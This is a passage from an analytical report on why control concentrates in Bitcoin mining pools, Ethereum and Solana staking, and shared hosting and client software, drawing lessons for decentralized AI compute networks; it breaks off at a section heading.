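Pools can produce similar drafts independently, because they choose from the same waiting transactions and most prefer the ones with the highest fees. Shared mistakes are harder to explain this way. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) describes one from 6 December 2024, when AntPool and ViaBTC found competing blocks at almost the same moment. If the next block contained no transactions besides the one paying the miner, it could claim only 3.125 bitcoin. AntPool, Poolin and Binance Pool sent their members jobs that claimed 3.28460944 bitcoin, while Braiins and Ultimus sent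 jobs that claimed 3.28466550. Every node would have rejected a block built from any of these jobs.

AntPool's wrong figure equalled the total from its last job for the previous block, so its software had probably failed to clear a stored value. F2Pool was building on ViaBTC's block during the same race, and its job was correct. The fault recurred on 10 and 20 December and on 1 March 2025, each time when AntPool or an associated pool had a block in a race. In March, the pools had their members working on an impossible block for about 35 seconds.

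b10c concludes that one entity operates all these pools. Five companies would hardly make the same error to the eighth decimal place within a second of each other, so the jobs very likely had a common source. Common ownership is less certain, since a small company could take its drafts from AntPool under a contract. Whoever builds the draft decides which transactions go in, so the pools count as one party for censorship either way. The difference is that an independent company could drop AntPool tomorrow and a subsidiary couldn't.

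b10c estimated that AntPool and these associates had about 40 per cent of the hashrate in 2024, roughly the share that had caused alarm when GHash.io reached it ten years earlier. This time, miners did not leave in comparable numbers. An ordinary pool ranking would have shown them AntPool at about 25 per cent, with a dozen smaller competitors.

### Why miners join pools

Pools exist because mining is a lottery. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts the network's hashrate at 1,038.6 exahashes per second from 27 November, or 1,038,600 petahashes (PH/s). Five recent machines provide about 1 PH/s. Bitcoin produces about 52,560 blocks a year, so a solo miner with h PH/s can expect

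λ = 52,560 × h / 1,038,600

blocks a year. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare independent events. The chance of finding no block all year is e^(−λ), and the standard deviation of the year's income, as a fraction of its average, is 1/√λ.

| Solo miner | Machines, roughly | Expected blocks a year | Chance of none | Standard deviation of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
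| 1 PH/s | 5 | 0.051 | 95% | 445% |
| 10 PH/s | 50 | 0.51 | 60% | 141% |
| 100 PH/s | 500 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 44% |
| 1,000 PH/s | 5,000 | 51 | practically nil | 14% |

The owner of five machines earns an average of 0.158 bitcoin a year, worth about $9,500 at the late November price. Mining alone, the owner has a 95 per cent chance of earning nothing in a year and a small chance of finding a block worth $187,000, but has to pay for electricity every month. A pool pays about $26 a day before its fee. After the fee, the average income is slightly lower than from mining alone, but almost every small miner joins a pool. Independent miners found 41 blocks in 2026 up to 28 November, fewer than one in every thousand, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026).

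This explains why pools exist but not why they are so large. Suppose a pool shares out whatever it finds. A pool with 1 per cent of the hashrate finds about 44 blocks a month, with a standard deviation of 15 per cent. A pool with 27 per cent finds nearly 1,200, with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. A miner might pay a little for the steadier income, but could also get it by splitting machines among several small pools.

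### Why guaranteed pay favours large pools

Most pools now pay members for their work whether or not the pool finds a block. Under pay-per-share (PPS), the operator pays a fixed price for each piece of work, equal to its expected share of the block reward. Full pay-per-share (FPPS) adds an average amount for transaction fees. In the Hashrate Index snapshot from mid-May 2026, pools that listed FPPS or the similar PPS+ had mined 78 per cent of the blocks. Only one entry, with under 1 per cent of blocks, listed a method that leaves members with the risk that the pool finds fewer blocks than expected.

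The operator now carries that luck and needs savings to survive a bad run. Let B be the block reward and f the pool's fee. For every block's worth of work that members do, the operator keeps fB on average, but its actual takings vary with a standard deviation of about B. For a random walk of this kind, the chance of ever using up a reserve R is roughly e^(−2fR/B). To hold that chance down to δ, the operator needs

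R = B × ln(1/δ) / 2f.

With a reward of 3.125 bitcoin and, for illustration, a fee of 2 per cent and a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin, the reserve R is about 540 bitcoin, or $32 million. The formula doesn't include the pool's size, so a small pool needs the same reserve as a large one.

A pool with 1 per cent of the hashrate would collect about 33 bitcoin a year in fees, and its reserve would equal 16 years of that income. For a pool with 27 per cent, the same reserve would equal about seven months of fees. If the large pool cuts its fee to 1 per cent and the small one has to follow, the small pool's required reserve doubles while its fee income halves, so the reserve would equal 66 years of fees.

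A small pool can avoid this problem by passing its members' work to a large pool that pays the guaranteed rate, while keeping its own brand, website and part of the fee. That would explain the relay pools. All five suspected relays in October's ranking list FPPS, which fits this explanation, although a pool with a wealthy parent company might also offer FPPS without being a relay. If the explanation is right, guaranteed pay leaves fewer pools choosing transactions even while the number of brands stays high.

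The guarantee also depends on the operator staying solvent. Poolin, one of the four leaders of 2019, was down to 0.2 per cent of blocks by June 2026 and applied for bankruptcy protection the following month, according to 吴说区块链's *吴说 7 月矿业资讯* (2026), a Chinese industry digest. Brooks's *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (2026) reports that Binance Pool was due to close on 10 November, after its hashrate fell from 26 exahashes to 8.2 in under a year. The article was automatically generated and nobody reviewed it, but other rankings show a similar slide. When a pool fails, its miners have to pick another one, and a large pool with a wealthy backer probably looks safest.

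### Chips, electricity and the Chinese ban

Bitmain gives AntPool a different advantage, because a company that sells mining machines knows who is about to start mining and can offer them a pool along with the hardware. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* calls AntPool the default choice for many of Bitmain's partners, in China and abroad. (Luxor, which publishes Hashrate Index, runs a competing pool.) AntPool's share under its own tag rose from about 10 per cent in 2020 to more than 25 per cent in 2024, then fell below 20 per cent at the end of that year. Hardware sales may have helped AntPool grow, but they haven't locked customers in.

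The machines themselves concentrate where electricity is cheap. Five 3.5-kilowatt machines use 420 kilowatt-hours a day and earn about $26 at late November's rates, so they break even at 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many households pay more than twice that. The miners who remain tend to be companies with long power contracts or sites next to a dam or gas field. Joining a pool doesn't offset a higher electricity price, because a pool pays everyone the same rate for the same work.

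Most Bitcoin mining took place in China until the government banned it in 2021. Foundry, a pool backed by the American firm Digital Currency Group, had mined its first blocks only a few months earlier. Miners then moved machines abroad, many of them to the United States, where Foundry was recruiting large mining companies that wanted a pool that would satisfy their auditors and lawyers. Foundry had about 17 per cent of the hashrate after one year, which made it the largest pool, and 30 per cent by January 2023. Ethereum still used mining then, and its second-largest pool, Spark Pool, suspended service on 30 September 2021 in response to Chinese regulation.

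The ban moved Bitcoin mining out of one government's control, but it doesn't fully explain the concentration that followed. The top two pools had a combined share of only about 35 per cent up to 2022. That share jumped afterwards, when AntPool was growing roughly as much as Foundry.

The lottery doesn't explain Foundry very well either. b10c thinks some of the large American companies in the pool have enough hashrate to mine alone. A company with 3 per cent of the network would find about 130 blocks a month, with a standard deviation of 9 per cent. A listed company could surely tolerate that much variation. MARA, a public mining company, runs its own pool and found 38 blocks in the October week. The companies that stay with Foundry presumably want predictable accounts and someone else to run the service.

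### How far the shares overstate the danger

Rankings of Bitcoin mining pools make ownership look more concentrated than it is, because a pool doesn't necessarily own the machines that mine through it. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) discuss this objection in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, and their own model attributes concentration to differences in cost. When they wrote, four pools mined more than half of the blocks, but they cite a 2017 estimate that it took eleven "large mining entities" to reach a majority of the computing power. Even by that estimate, a small group controlled the majority.

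Payment records also suggest that mining is concentrated. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2019) traced payouts from the three largest pools and found that in each, fewer than 18 members received over half of the identified payouts. Some of those recipients may be hosting companies or wallet services that pass the money on to many owners, so these figures probably overstate concentration. A National Bureau of Economic Research study, reported by Fortune (2021), found that concentration among miners falls after sharp price rises, so Bitcoin is more exposed to a majority attack after a crash. Bitcoin fell from about $81,000 to under $60,000 between 29 October and 27 November 2026.

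Because pool operators don't own the mining machines, members can leave, but a dishonest operator also has less to lose. If an attack ruined Bitcoin, the operator would lose a service business, while the miners would be left with specialized hardware that has no other use.

*Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) is more optimistic. It argues that pools let in small miners who otherwise couldn't take part, which is clearly right. It also argues that miners have a reason to leave an oversized pool, because their income and wealth depend on Bitcoin's health. But this runs into a free-rider problem, since a small miner who leaves goes to some trouble and barely changes the pool's share. GHash.io's decline suggests that miners can overcome this problem when the danger is widely publicized. They had far less prompting to act in 2024, when the combined share appeared under a dozen names.

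The best-developed case for calm comes from Cong, He and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*. Their argument has three steps:

1. Miners want to reduce risk, but they can do so by spreading their machines over several pools. They don't need one giant pool.
2. Extra hashrate anywhere makes mining harder for everyone. A large pool suffers more from this than a small one, because it already has so much hashrate whose earnings would drop. It therefore has less reason to recruit and sets a higher fee.
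3. The higher fee attracts proportionally fewer new miners, so large pools grow more slowly than small ones and no single pool takes over.

Some of the record fits this account. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* found miners working for more than one pool. Foundry's share stopped growing at around 30 per cent and has stayed near or below that level, except for a spell at about 35 per cent in early 2025. AntPool's share under its own tag also fell from its peak. No pool has publicly held a majority since GHash.io.

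But the model also implies that the largest pool should grow more slowly than its rivals, and Foundry, already the largest, went from 17 to 30 per cent in little more than a year. GHash.io also fits the model poorly, because fees didn't stop it from passing half, and it shrank after a public scare and a promise to cap its size. The theory rules out one dominant pool, but it is compatible with a poorly decentralized network in which Foundry and AntPool's group together have 58 per cent.

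Guaranteed pay weakens the incentive to spread machines across pools. A member who receives the same rate every day doesn't depend on a pool's luck and bears only the risk that the operator goes bankrupt, which is a reason to prefer the best-funded pool. A miner who does divide machines among AntPool, Braiins and Binance Pool may still be working on draft blocks from a single source. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* also notes that Cong and colleagues allow for "passive" hashrate, which stays in a pool because nobody has reconsidered it. This gives an established pool an advantage that its fees and service may not justify.

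### Which causes depend on the lottery

The need to smooth out winnings is specific to Bitcoin's design, and so is the reserve of 540 bitcoin, which an operator needs only because it promises steady pay for work that earns a random prize. An AI network that pays a known amount for each verified unit of work has neither problem. A provider with one millionth of such a network's GPUs would receive one millionth of the pay each day, instead of waiting two decades for a prize, and would not need a pool to steady its income. This removes the main reason small Bitcoin miners gave up choosing their own transactions.

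Designers of a compute network can accidentally recreate the lottery-like payouts of Bitcoin mining. If a network pays only the best entry in each round, or cuts rewards steeply by rank, most participants will earn nothing for long stretches and will want to share winnings. Rental income can be just as uneven, since a GPU owner may wait weeks for a customer. An intermediary that paid owners a fixed monthly rent would take on that risk and need a reserve. A large intermediary could carry the reserve more easily because it could spread the idle time over more machines.

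The other causes don't depend on chance. Electricity costs the same whether a chip is guessing numbers or training a model. A hardware maker that also ran a coordination service could steer its customers towards it, and a government could force GPUs out of a country, as China did with mining machines. Large companies would still want a counterparty that their auditors recognize. Several AI services with separate names could also relay all their work through one party's scoring system, and counting the names wouldn't reveal this.

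## What staking networks show

Ethereum switched from mining to staking on 15 September 2022, so the two systems can be compared on one blockchain. Validators, who replaced miners, don't need special chips or cheap electricity. If those needs were the main reasons mining was concentrated, control of Ethereum should have spread out after the switch.

On Ethereum, a validator is an account with a deposit of 32 ether, and one party can run thousands of them. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) covers the period from December 2020, when the staking system began running alongside the mined chain, to 15 May 2023. By then there were 572,497 active validators. The researchers used public labels to identify who ran each one, and found that the exchange Coinbase alone had 81,165.

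In Ethereum's last two years of mining, two or three pools together held a majority of the hashrate. Staking began more evenly but quickly became concentrated. Its Nakamoto coefficient reached a low in late 2021, when the three largest stakers held more than a third of the stake, enough to stop new blocks from becoming final. Stake became less concentrated from 2022 onwards, and by May 2023 it took seven parties to exceed one third and 20 to exceed one half.

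Twenty is the figure to compare with mining's two or three, because both use a threshold of one half. Most of this large apparent improvement depends on how a single service, Lido, is counted.

### Is Lido one party or thirty?

Lido takes deposits of ether and spreads them among professional node operators, who run the validators. In return, depositors get stETH, a token they can sell or use as collateral while their ether stays locked. In May 2023, Lido had 32.75 per cent of the stake, split among 30 operators at about 1.1 per cent each. The coefficient of 20 is calculated as if every operator were independent.

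Grandjean and colleagues also ran the numbers with Lido, and three smaller services like it, as one party each:

| Measure | Mining | Staking, operators counted separately | Staking, each service as one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto coefficient at one half | 2–3 | 20 | 3* |
| Nakamoto coefficient at one third | – | 7 | 2* |
| HHI | about 1,300 | about 460† | about 1,300 |

*At the switch in September 2022. †Average since December 2020. The other staking figures are for May 2023.

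In the right-hand column, staking is no more decentralized than mining was. Lido's operators can reasonably be counted separately or together. They are separate companies with their own machines, so a fault or a court order at one affects about 1 per cent of Ethereum. But all the deposits depend on the same smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), and a bug in them, or a hostile takeover of Lido's governance, could affect every operator at once.

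Lido's operators could also profit by acting together. Each Ethereum block's proposer is known at least six minutes ahead, and a party that knows it has several blocks in a row can manipulate prices more cheaply. When the operators are counted separately, no party had ever had more than eight blocks in a row, but Lido as a whole had runs of up to 13. An auditor worried about outages should therefore count each operator, while one worried about collusion or a captured vote should count Lido as a single party.

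### Lido's share falls and a single owner's rises

Lido had 32 per cent of all staked ether when Fortune (2022) reported on worries about its size. Its share was still 32 per cent in February 2025, then fell to 25 per cent by July, according to ForkLog's *Lido’s Share in Ethereum Staking Drops to 25%* (2025). The research firm Four Pillars (2026) puts the share at 20.7 per cent in June 2026.

The ether staked through Lido more than doubled between May 2022 and June 2026, from 4.1 million to 8.6 million, but Lido's share fell because the total staked more than tripled. Four Pillars attributes much of the recent growth in the total to funds and companies, which care more about compliance and keeping their assets separate than about having a token to trade. They tend to run their own validators or hire specialist firms.

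One of these companies is Bitmine, which owns nearly 5 per cent of all ether. It had about 5.227 million ether staked on 15 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bitmine's Full Ether (ETH) Stake Scenario Projects $285 Million in Annualized Rewards* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) puts the total for all stakers at 43.8 million at the end of September, so Bitmine has roughly 12 per cent of the stake. If Lido's share hasn't moved much since June, the two together hold just under a third. If Lido counts as one party, it now takes three parties to exceed a third, compared with two in May 2023.

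That is a small improvement at best. Lido's depositors can withdraw, and its stake is spread across dozens of separate companies. Bitmine owns its ether, so it has no depositors who could leave if it misbehaved.

Lido's own head of node operators, Will Shannon, thinks exchanges are the bigger danger. In Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), he says that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together hold around 30 per cent of the stake and run most of it in-house. This figure looks too high. ForkLog put Binance at 8.3 per cent and Coinbase at 6.9 per cent in July 2025, so Kraken would need about 15 per cent to bring the total to 30. However, unidentified validators then held 19 per cent of the stake, and some of those could be exchanges. Lido's stake is also less evenly spread than Shannon's count of 700 operators suggests, since 34 of them run about 88 per cent of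 it.

### Delegated staking on Solana

Solana, another large proof-of-stake blockchain, lets anyone run a validator and lets token holders delegate to any validator. In *Does Delegation Deliver?*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) tracked the network from 9 December 2024 to 15 March 2026. About every two days, they recorded the validators' stake, commission, location and reliability, along with the accounts that delegated to them. The data cover 2,060 validators in total.

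Over those 15 months, the number of active validators on Solana fell from 1,397 to 775. Nearly all the validators that left were small. The Nakamoto coefficient, the number of validators needed to reach a third of the stake, stayed at about 20, and it still took about 80 to reach two thirds. Motepalli and Jacobsen, who studied ten other chains, express the coefficient as a percentage of all validators. By that measure, Solana became more decentralized, rising from 1.4 to 2.6 per cent, but only because the total number of validators fell.

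Control over delegation is even more concentrated. The number of delegators grew from 450,000 to about 600,000, yet the largest 10 to 17 accounts held a third of the stake. Some of these accounts belong to intermediaries, which place tokens for many owners. Exchanges, staking pools and delegation programmes directed at least 35 per cent of all stake. The count therefore measures how concentrated control is, not ownership. It may understate that concentration, because a few of the accounts each hold almost exactly 5 million SOL (Solana's token), which suggests that one large holding was split up.

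Some intermediaries help small validators. The Solana Foundation pays the voting costs of eligible new validators for a year and matches part of their stake. This keeps more of them in business, but it also gives the Foundation a lot of influence over which ones survive. Of the validators that left, 71 per cent had once received this support and became unprofitable after losing it.

Validators also moved closer together. Germany's share of the stake rose from about 10 to 30 per cent, and on some days in January 2026 it exceeded a third. The top five countries' combined share rose from 70 to 80 per cent. Much of this happened because validators moved to data centres in Frankfurt, which has one of the world's largest internet exchange points. Solana allows only 400 milliseconds per block, so validators with faster connections to the others earn more.

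Sokoto and colleagues conclude that delegation has not spread power, that it pays validators adequately only on average, and that it rewards reliable operation only weakly. They recommend that rewards rise less than proportionally with stake and that staking pools publish their rules for choosing validators. They also acknowledge that some validator departures were healthy. SOL lost about 60 per cent of its dollar value over the period, and a network that is worth less can support fewer validators.

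### Three other chains

Solana's coefficient of 20 is high for delegated staking. The other figures here come from October 2024 snapshots by Motepalli and Jacobsen, who counted validators without checking who owned them.

| Blockchain | Validators | Needed for one third | Needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana (March 2026) | 775 | about 20 | about 80 |
| Sui | 108 | 17 | 43 |
| Cosmos | 200 | 7 | 24 |
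| Polygon | 105 | 4 | 12 |

Blocking Cosmos took fewer than half as many validators as blocking Sui, even though Cosmos had nearly twice as many in total. Sui requires a large minimum stake, which excludes the smallest validators and leaves the rest closer in size. On Polygon, four validators could have censored an application, even though the network's HHI was only about 510, which a competition authority would regard as a healthy market.

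### Why compounding doesn't explain it

Roşu and Saleh (2020) show in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* that compounding rewards do not explain this concentration when rewards are proportional to stake. The popular explanation is that the rich get richer because large holders win more rewards, stake them and then win even more.

Suppose there are N coins and an investor has a share π of them. The network creates R new coins and gives them to one investor, chosen at random in proportion to holdings. With probability π, our investor wins and has πN + R coins. Otherwise, the investor still has πN. Either way, the total is now N + R, so the expected new share is

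[π(πN + R) + (1 − π)πN] / (N + R) = π(N + R) / (N + R) = π.

Each investor's expected share stays the same. If ten investors hold one coin each and one of them wins a new coin, the winner's share rises from 10 per cent to 18.2 per cent (2/11) and the others' shares fall to 9.1 per cent (1/11). Each investor has a 10 per cent chance of the large gain and a 90 per cent chance of the small loss, and these cancel out. A rich investor wins more often than a poor one but also loses a larger share of the total when someone else wins.

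Actual shares can still drift through luck, and they drift more when rewards are large relative to the coins that already exist. If each reward is one coin and nobody trades, the long-run variance of an investor's share is π(1 − π)/(N + 1), where π is the investor's initial share and N is the initial number of coins. For an investor who starts with 10 per cent, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points if the network starts with 10,000 coins. If it starts with 20, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, so the first few winners could end up with a lasting advantage.

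*Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol* (2022) extends the model to investors who start with a tiny fraction of the coins. It finds that their shares can be volatile or shrink towards nothing, depending on the size of the holding and the reward scheme. Their average share can still stay the same, because a few lucky small holders gain enough to offset the losses of the many.

Luck matters less on Ethereum than in Bitcoin mining. At 2023 reward rates, a single validator earned slightly more than half of its income from routine votes every few minutes, and the rest from proposing a block about every two and a half months.

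The model also assumes, wrongly, that everyone stakes and that running a validator costs nothing. Only 35.9 per cent of ether was staked in September 2026, so stakers were gaining new coins at the expense of people who only held theirs. This benefits large and small stakers alike, but running costs favour large ones.

### What does push stake together

Every Solana validator pays a fee for each vote it casts, totaling 2.16 SOL every two days, and needs similar hardware regardless of its stake. By March 2026 the total came to about 2.8 SOL every two days, or $45,000 a year at the price then. If a validator with stake s earns rs and pays a fixed cost c, its net return per token is r − c/s, which rises with s. Large validators can therefore charge delegators a lower commission and still make more money.

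The accounts that Sokoto and colleagues reconstructed fit this well. At the start, the median validator took in 2 to 3 SOL every two days, close to break-even, while the average was more than ten times higher. At times, up to 45 per cent of validators were losing money, and 78 per cent of those that left were unprofitable at the time. Roşu and Saleh had argued that staking avoids the cost differences that concentrate mining, because everyone pays the same price for a coin. Their argument holds for buying stake, but the cost of using it to run a validator still varies.

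Fixed costs are a weaker explanation for Ethereum, where the hardware is modest. Large stakers spread its cost over many validators, and they are slightly more reliable. Grandjean and colleagues found that parties with at least 1,000 validators completed about 1 per cent more of their votes and blocks than smaller parties, and expected this to make the large parties grow disproportionately. The effect must be very slow. If staking yields 5 per cent a year, doing 1 per cent better adds 0.05 percentage points a year, and after ten years of compounding a large staker would have gained about half a per cent relative to a small one.

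Tradable staking tokens better explain Lido's rise. A token like stETH is most useful when many exchanges, lenders and other services accept it, and they prefer to accept one that many people already hold. This gives new depositors a good reason to choose the largest service, even if a smaller one charges less. Lido describes the decision as a choice between control and liquidity, since depositors give up most of their say in who runs the validators. Long waits for new validators also helped Lido. In May 2023, a new validator had to queue for more than 26 days before it could earn anything, whereas a buyer of stETH started earning at once.

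Lido's recent record shows the limits of this advantage. It attracts only people who want a token they can use elsewhere, and many of the funds and companies that arrived after 2025 did not want one. Lido lost more than a third of its market share even though no rival token replaced it.

Another common explanation is that delegators lazily choose whoever is at the top of a list. The Solana data only partly support this. Older validators and those with more stake were less likely to grow than newer, smaller ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if most people chose the biggest name. (A tiny validator that gains a few tokens counts as having grown, though, so this barely affects the overall distribution.)

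Delegators responded more to official approval and commission than to reliability. A typical validator had a 29 per cent chance of gaining stake over the period, and approval by the Solana Foundation added 32 percentage points. Some of that increase is probably the Foundation's own stake rather than other delegators following its lead. A cut in a validator's commission raised the chance that its stake would grow within two days from 47 to 66 per cent, and a rise lowered it to 27 per cent. Validators that recovered from an outage were, if anything, more likely to gain stake afterwards.

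Many holders don't monitor their validators at all. Sokoto and colleagues found 309 validators that had switched their commission between 0 and 100 per cent, apparently to attract delegators and then keep all of their voting rewards. Two of them did it more than 170 times each. Holders who don't want to watch for this can let a staking pool or an exchange choose validators for them, which gives a steady return close to the median but adds to the stake that intermediaries control.

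### The specialists who build the blocks

Most Ethereum validators let specialists, called builders, choose the transactions in their blocks, because selecting and ordering transactions profitably takes fast software and good information. The validator requests a finished block through an intermediary, called a relay, and signs the one with the highest bid. By 2023, according to Grandjean and colleagues, validators were using this system for more than 90 per cent of blocks.

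The arrangement lets small validators earn nearly as much from a block as a large firm with its own trading experts. But competition to build blocks favours whoever can extract the most value from them, and Ethereum's designers expect only a few builders to succeed. They accepted concentration among builders to avoid it among validators, who still do the voting.

Builders can do less harm than a majority of validators. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (Brown, 2023) points out that builders can't halt the chain or rewrite it, because a validator can build its own block if the service fails. But builders can leave out transactions, and several prominent builders and relays did. The affected transactions took about 68 per cent longer to get into a block. The fewer builders there are, the longer such a delay could last. An auditor who cares about censorship therefore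 has to count builders and relays as well as stake.

### Which causes an AI network could inherit

An AI network that paid exactly in proportion to stake would have the same neutral starting point as Ethereum. Luck would be most dangerous at launch, when new tokens are plentiful compared with the existing supply. A network that began with a small supply and high emissions could give its earliest participants a large share that later rewards would not reduce.

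Payment by reputation could be worse. Suppose two providers have done 60 and 40 per cent of the work so far. If the network assigns the next job in proportion to past work, their expected shares stay the same. If customers favour the better-known provider more strongly, so that each provider's chance is proportional to the square of its past share, the larger provider has a 69 per cent chance of getting the job and its expected share grows. A marketplace that lists the most-used provider first in its search results could easily have this effect unintentionally.

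AI compute networks would almost certainly have fixed costs too. A validator that scores updates by testing them on samples of text needs much the same GPUs whether it has 1 per cent of the stake or 20. If income depends on stake, small validators will run at a loss or copy someone else's scores. Copying scores would be like buying a finished block, except that a validator that had sold its GPUs could not go back to scoring updates itself.

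Judging whether a validator scores AI models well is harder than checking whether a Solana validator was online, and Solana delegators gave little weight even to that. If an AI network allowed delegation, its delegators would probably rely on price and on the operator's list of approved validators. The operator would then influence both who joins the network and who gets the votes. A tradable token for delegated stake could also create an advantage like Lido's, if enough other services accepted it.

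Providers' incentive to locate in Frankfurt depends more on the design. In Covenant-72B, nodes worked for 20 minutes between exchanges, so a few milliseconds of delay made no difference. A method like Orion-100B's, which passes data between nodes within every training step, gives providers a much stronger reason to put their machines close together.

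## Dependence on shared hosting, software and network providers

Solana's validators gathered in Frankfurt because those with faster connections earn more, and many of them rent servers from the same few companies. Those companies may own no stake, so a count of stakeholders leaves them out. But a fault in one company's network can cut off dozens of independent validators at once, and the company can drop customers it doesn't want. Shared software carries a similar risk.

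### Bitcoin's network in 2021

Sultanik and colleagues at Trail of Bits investigated these dependencies for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Throughout 2021 they crawled the Bitcoin network, querying each node for its list of other nodes' addresses. In June, 21 per cent of the nodes were running an old version of Bitcoin Core with known vulnerabilities. About half of the public nodes had addresses on German, French and American networks. The top four of these networks belonged to the hosting companies Hetzner, OVH, DigitalOcean and Amazon.

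The best-known figure in the study is that 60 per cent of Bitcoin traffic passes through three internet providers. Sultanik and colleagues took it from a 2017 paper, not from the crawl, so it was already five years old when they published it. Their figures for Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, are also hard to use, because they put the share of Bitcoin nodes that use Tor at about half in one passage and about 20 per cent in another.

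An internet provider can't forge a Bitcoin payment, but it can delay news of a block. Miners who haven't received the latest block waste their work on an old one, which helps an attacker who has no such delay. Suppose blocks appear at an average rate λ and take time Δ to reach honest miners. An attacker with share β of the hashrate can then outrun them if

β > (1 − β) / (1 + (1 − β)λΔ).

Without any delay, the attacker needs half of the hashrate. At one block every ten minutes, a delay of about 8 minutes lowers the threshold to 40 per cent, and one of 38 minutes lowers it to 20 per cent. AntPool and its suspected relays, which had 31.7 per cent in October 2026, would need a delay of about 17 minutes. Delaying every other large pool for that long would be difficult. Bitcoin Core has also encrypted traffic between nodes by default since 2024, which makes selective interference harder, although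 a provider can still cut a connection.

### Hosting and software shares in 2026

More recent measurements mostly cover Ethereum and Solana. The share of Ethereum nodes in data centres has hardly changed in seven years. Abrosimova (2019) reported that 61.6 per cent of nodes ran on cloud servers, and that Amazon alone hosted a quarter of all nodes. ForkLog's *Messari researchers flag centralisation of Ethereum and Solana nodes* (2022) put the share at 65 per cent. Three companies hosted 69 per cent of those, or about 45 per cent of all nodes. *Ethereum After the Merge* (Neumueller, 2026), a Cambridge University study, found 64 per cent of nodes in data centres and about 40 per cent of all nodes with Hetzner, Amazon and OVH. The methods differ, but Ethereum's switch from mining to staking evidently didn't move many nodes into people's homes.

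Teraswitch hosted 27.3 per cent of the stake on Solana in August 2026, according to the staking company InfStones. *Latitude server outage hits Solana validators, users report stolen funds* (Wise, 2026) cites an estimate of 15 per cent for Latitude in December, though other estimates range from 10 to 20 per cent. If neither share has changed much, the two companies together host over 40 per cent of the stake.

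Software is more concentrated than hosting. An Ethereum node runs two programs: an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which follows the votes on blocks. Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* lists the clients that nodes were running in June 2026. For Solana, EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) reports figures from researchers at the investment company Fidelity.

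| Shared service | Largest supplier | Share | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum hosting | Hetzner, Amazon and OVH combined | about 40% of nodes | Only together |
| Ethereum consensus client | Lighthouse | 55% of nodes | Yes |
| Ethereum execution client | Geth | 40% of nodes | Yes |
| Solana hosting | Teraswitch | 27% of stake | No |
| Solana validator software | Jito versions | 63% of stake | Yes |

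The Solana software figure may understate how much validators depend on shared code. Validators with another 26 per cent of the stake ran versions called Harmonic, but the Fidelity researchers warned that several configurations share code from a program called Agave. A bug in that code could affect validators running software with different names.

### Why counting nodes and counting stake give different answers

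Neumueller estimated that Ethereum had 8,522 nodes and about 894,000 validators, an average of 105 validators per node. A hobbyist's computer running one validator counts as one node, and so does an exchange's server running thousands. Counting nodes therefore greatly overstates hobbyists' share of the vote.

In early 2024, the Ethereum client Geth ran on 63.9 per cent of Ethereum nodes, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum Software Client Centralization Sparks Concern*. Another estimate from that time put it on 84 per cent of validators. Coinbase, Binance and Kraken, which together ran a large number of validators, used only Geth.

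On Ethereum, the difference seems to run the other way, with Hetzner and OVH hosting a smaller share of validators than of nodes. Four Pillars put Hetzner at 6.5 per cent of validators and OVH at 5.1 per cent in July 2026, whereas the two companies and Amazon together host 40 per cent of nodes. Large stakers may prefer other hosts, but the validator estimate is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many validators run behind each node, according to Neumueller, quoted in The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026).

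An auditor should count the affected stake to judge whether a hosting provider or a software bug could stop the chain. The number of affected nodes matters more for whether the public can still get a copy of the ledger and check it.

### Hetzner expels Solana's validators

In August 2022, Hetzner announced in a Reddit post that its terms barred mining and anything "even remotely related", including staking. It hosted roughly 10 per cent of Ethereum nodes at the time, according to *Ethereum Could Get Kicked Off Cloud Host* (2022). Hetzner acted first against Solana, blocking the validators on its servers on 2 November. This took about a thousand validators offline, with roughly a fifth of the network's stake. The chain kept running because it halts only when at least a third of the stake is offline.

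The validators that survived had to find other hosts because Hetzner didn't let them back. By 2026, Teraswitch hosted a larger share of Solana's stake than Hetzner had. Hetzner had warned Ethereum's node operators but not expelled them, and most stayed. It is still one of their three largest hosts, although Neumueller thinks its terms may have changed since.

### Teraswitch loses its connections

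On 12 August 2026, a routing error at Teraswitch cut off 12 sites, from London to Tokyo, for about 33 minutes. According to InfStones, 102 of Solana's 699 validators stopped voting. These 15 per cent of validators held 28.83 per cent of the stake. Solana Compass notes that losing a further 4.5 percentage points of stake would have stopped the network from finalizing blocks. The network kept producing blocks throughout, and Solana (2026) stressed that it had no downtime.

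Some of the lost stake was on hosts other than Teraswitch, including Latitude, which suggests that those hosts may have depended on Teraswitch's connections. An auditor who grouped validators by the company they paid would have missed this dependence.

There is little sign that validators left Teraswitch afterwards. The Fidelity researchers found about 29 per cent of the stake on a single network in October. EconoTimes doesn't name the network, but the obvious candidate is Teraswitch, whose August share was slightly lower. The 29 per cent share exceeded the 25 per cent limit in the Solana Foundation's delegation programme, which applies only to validators that want the Foundation's support.

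A second incident was a security failure at Latitude in December. The company took its management system offline on 7 December and suspended access to its virtual machines, while customers reported intruders and stolen funds. Latitude said its physical servers, the kind it markets to Solana validators, stayed online. According to Wise, some validators store their identity key in a file on the server. An intruder at a large host could therefore steal from many owners, or impersonate them, without causing an outage that would alert anyone.

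### A bug in Prysm

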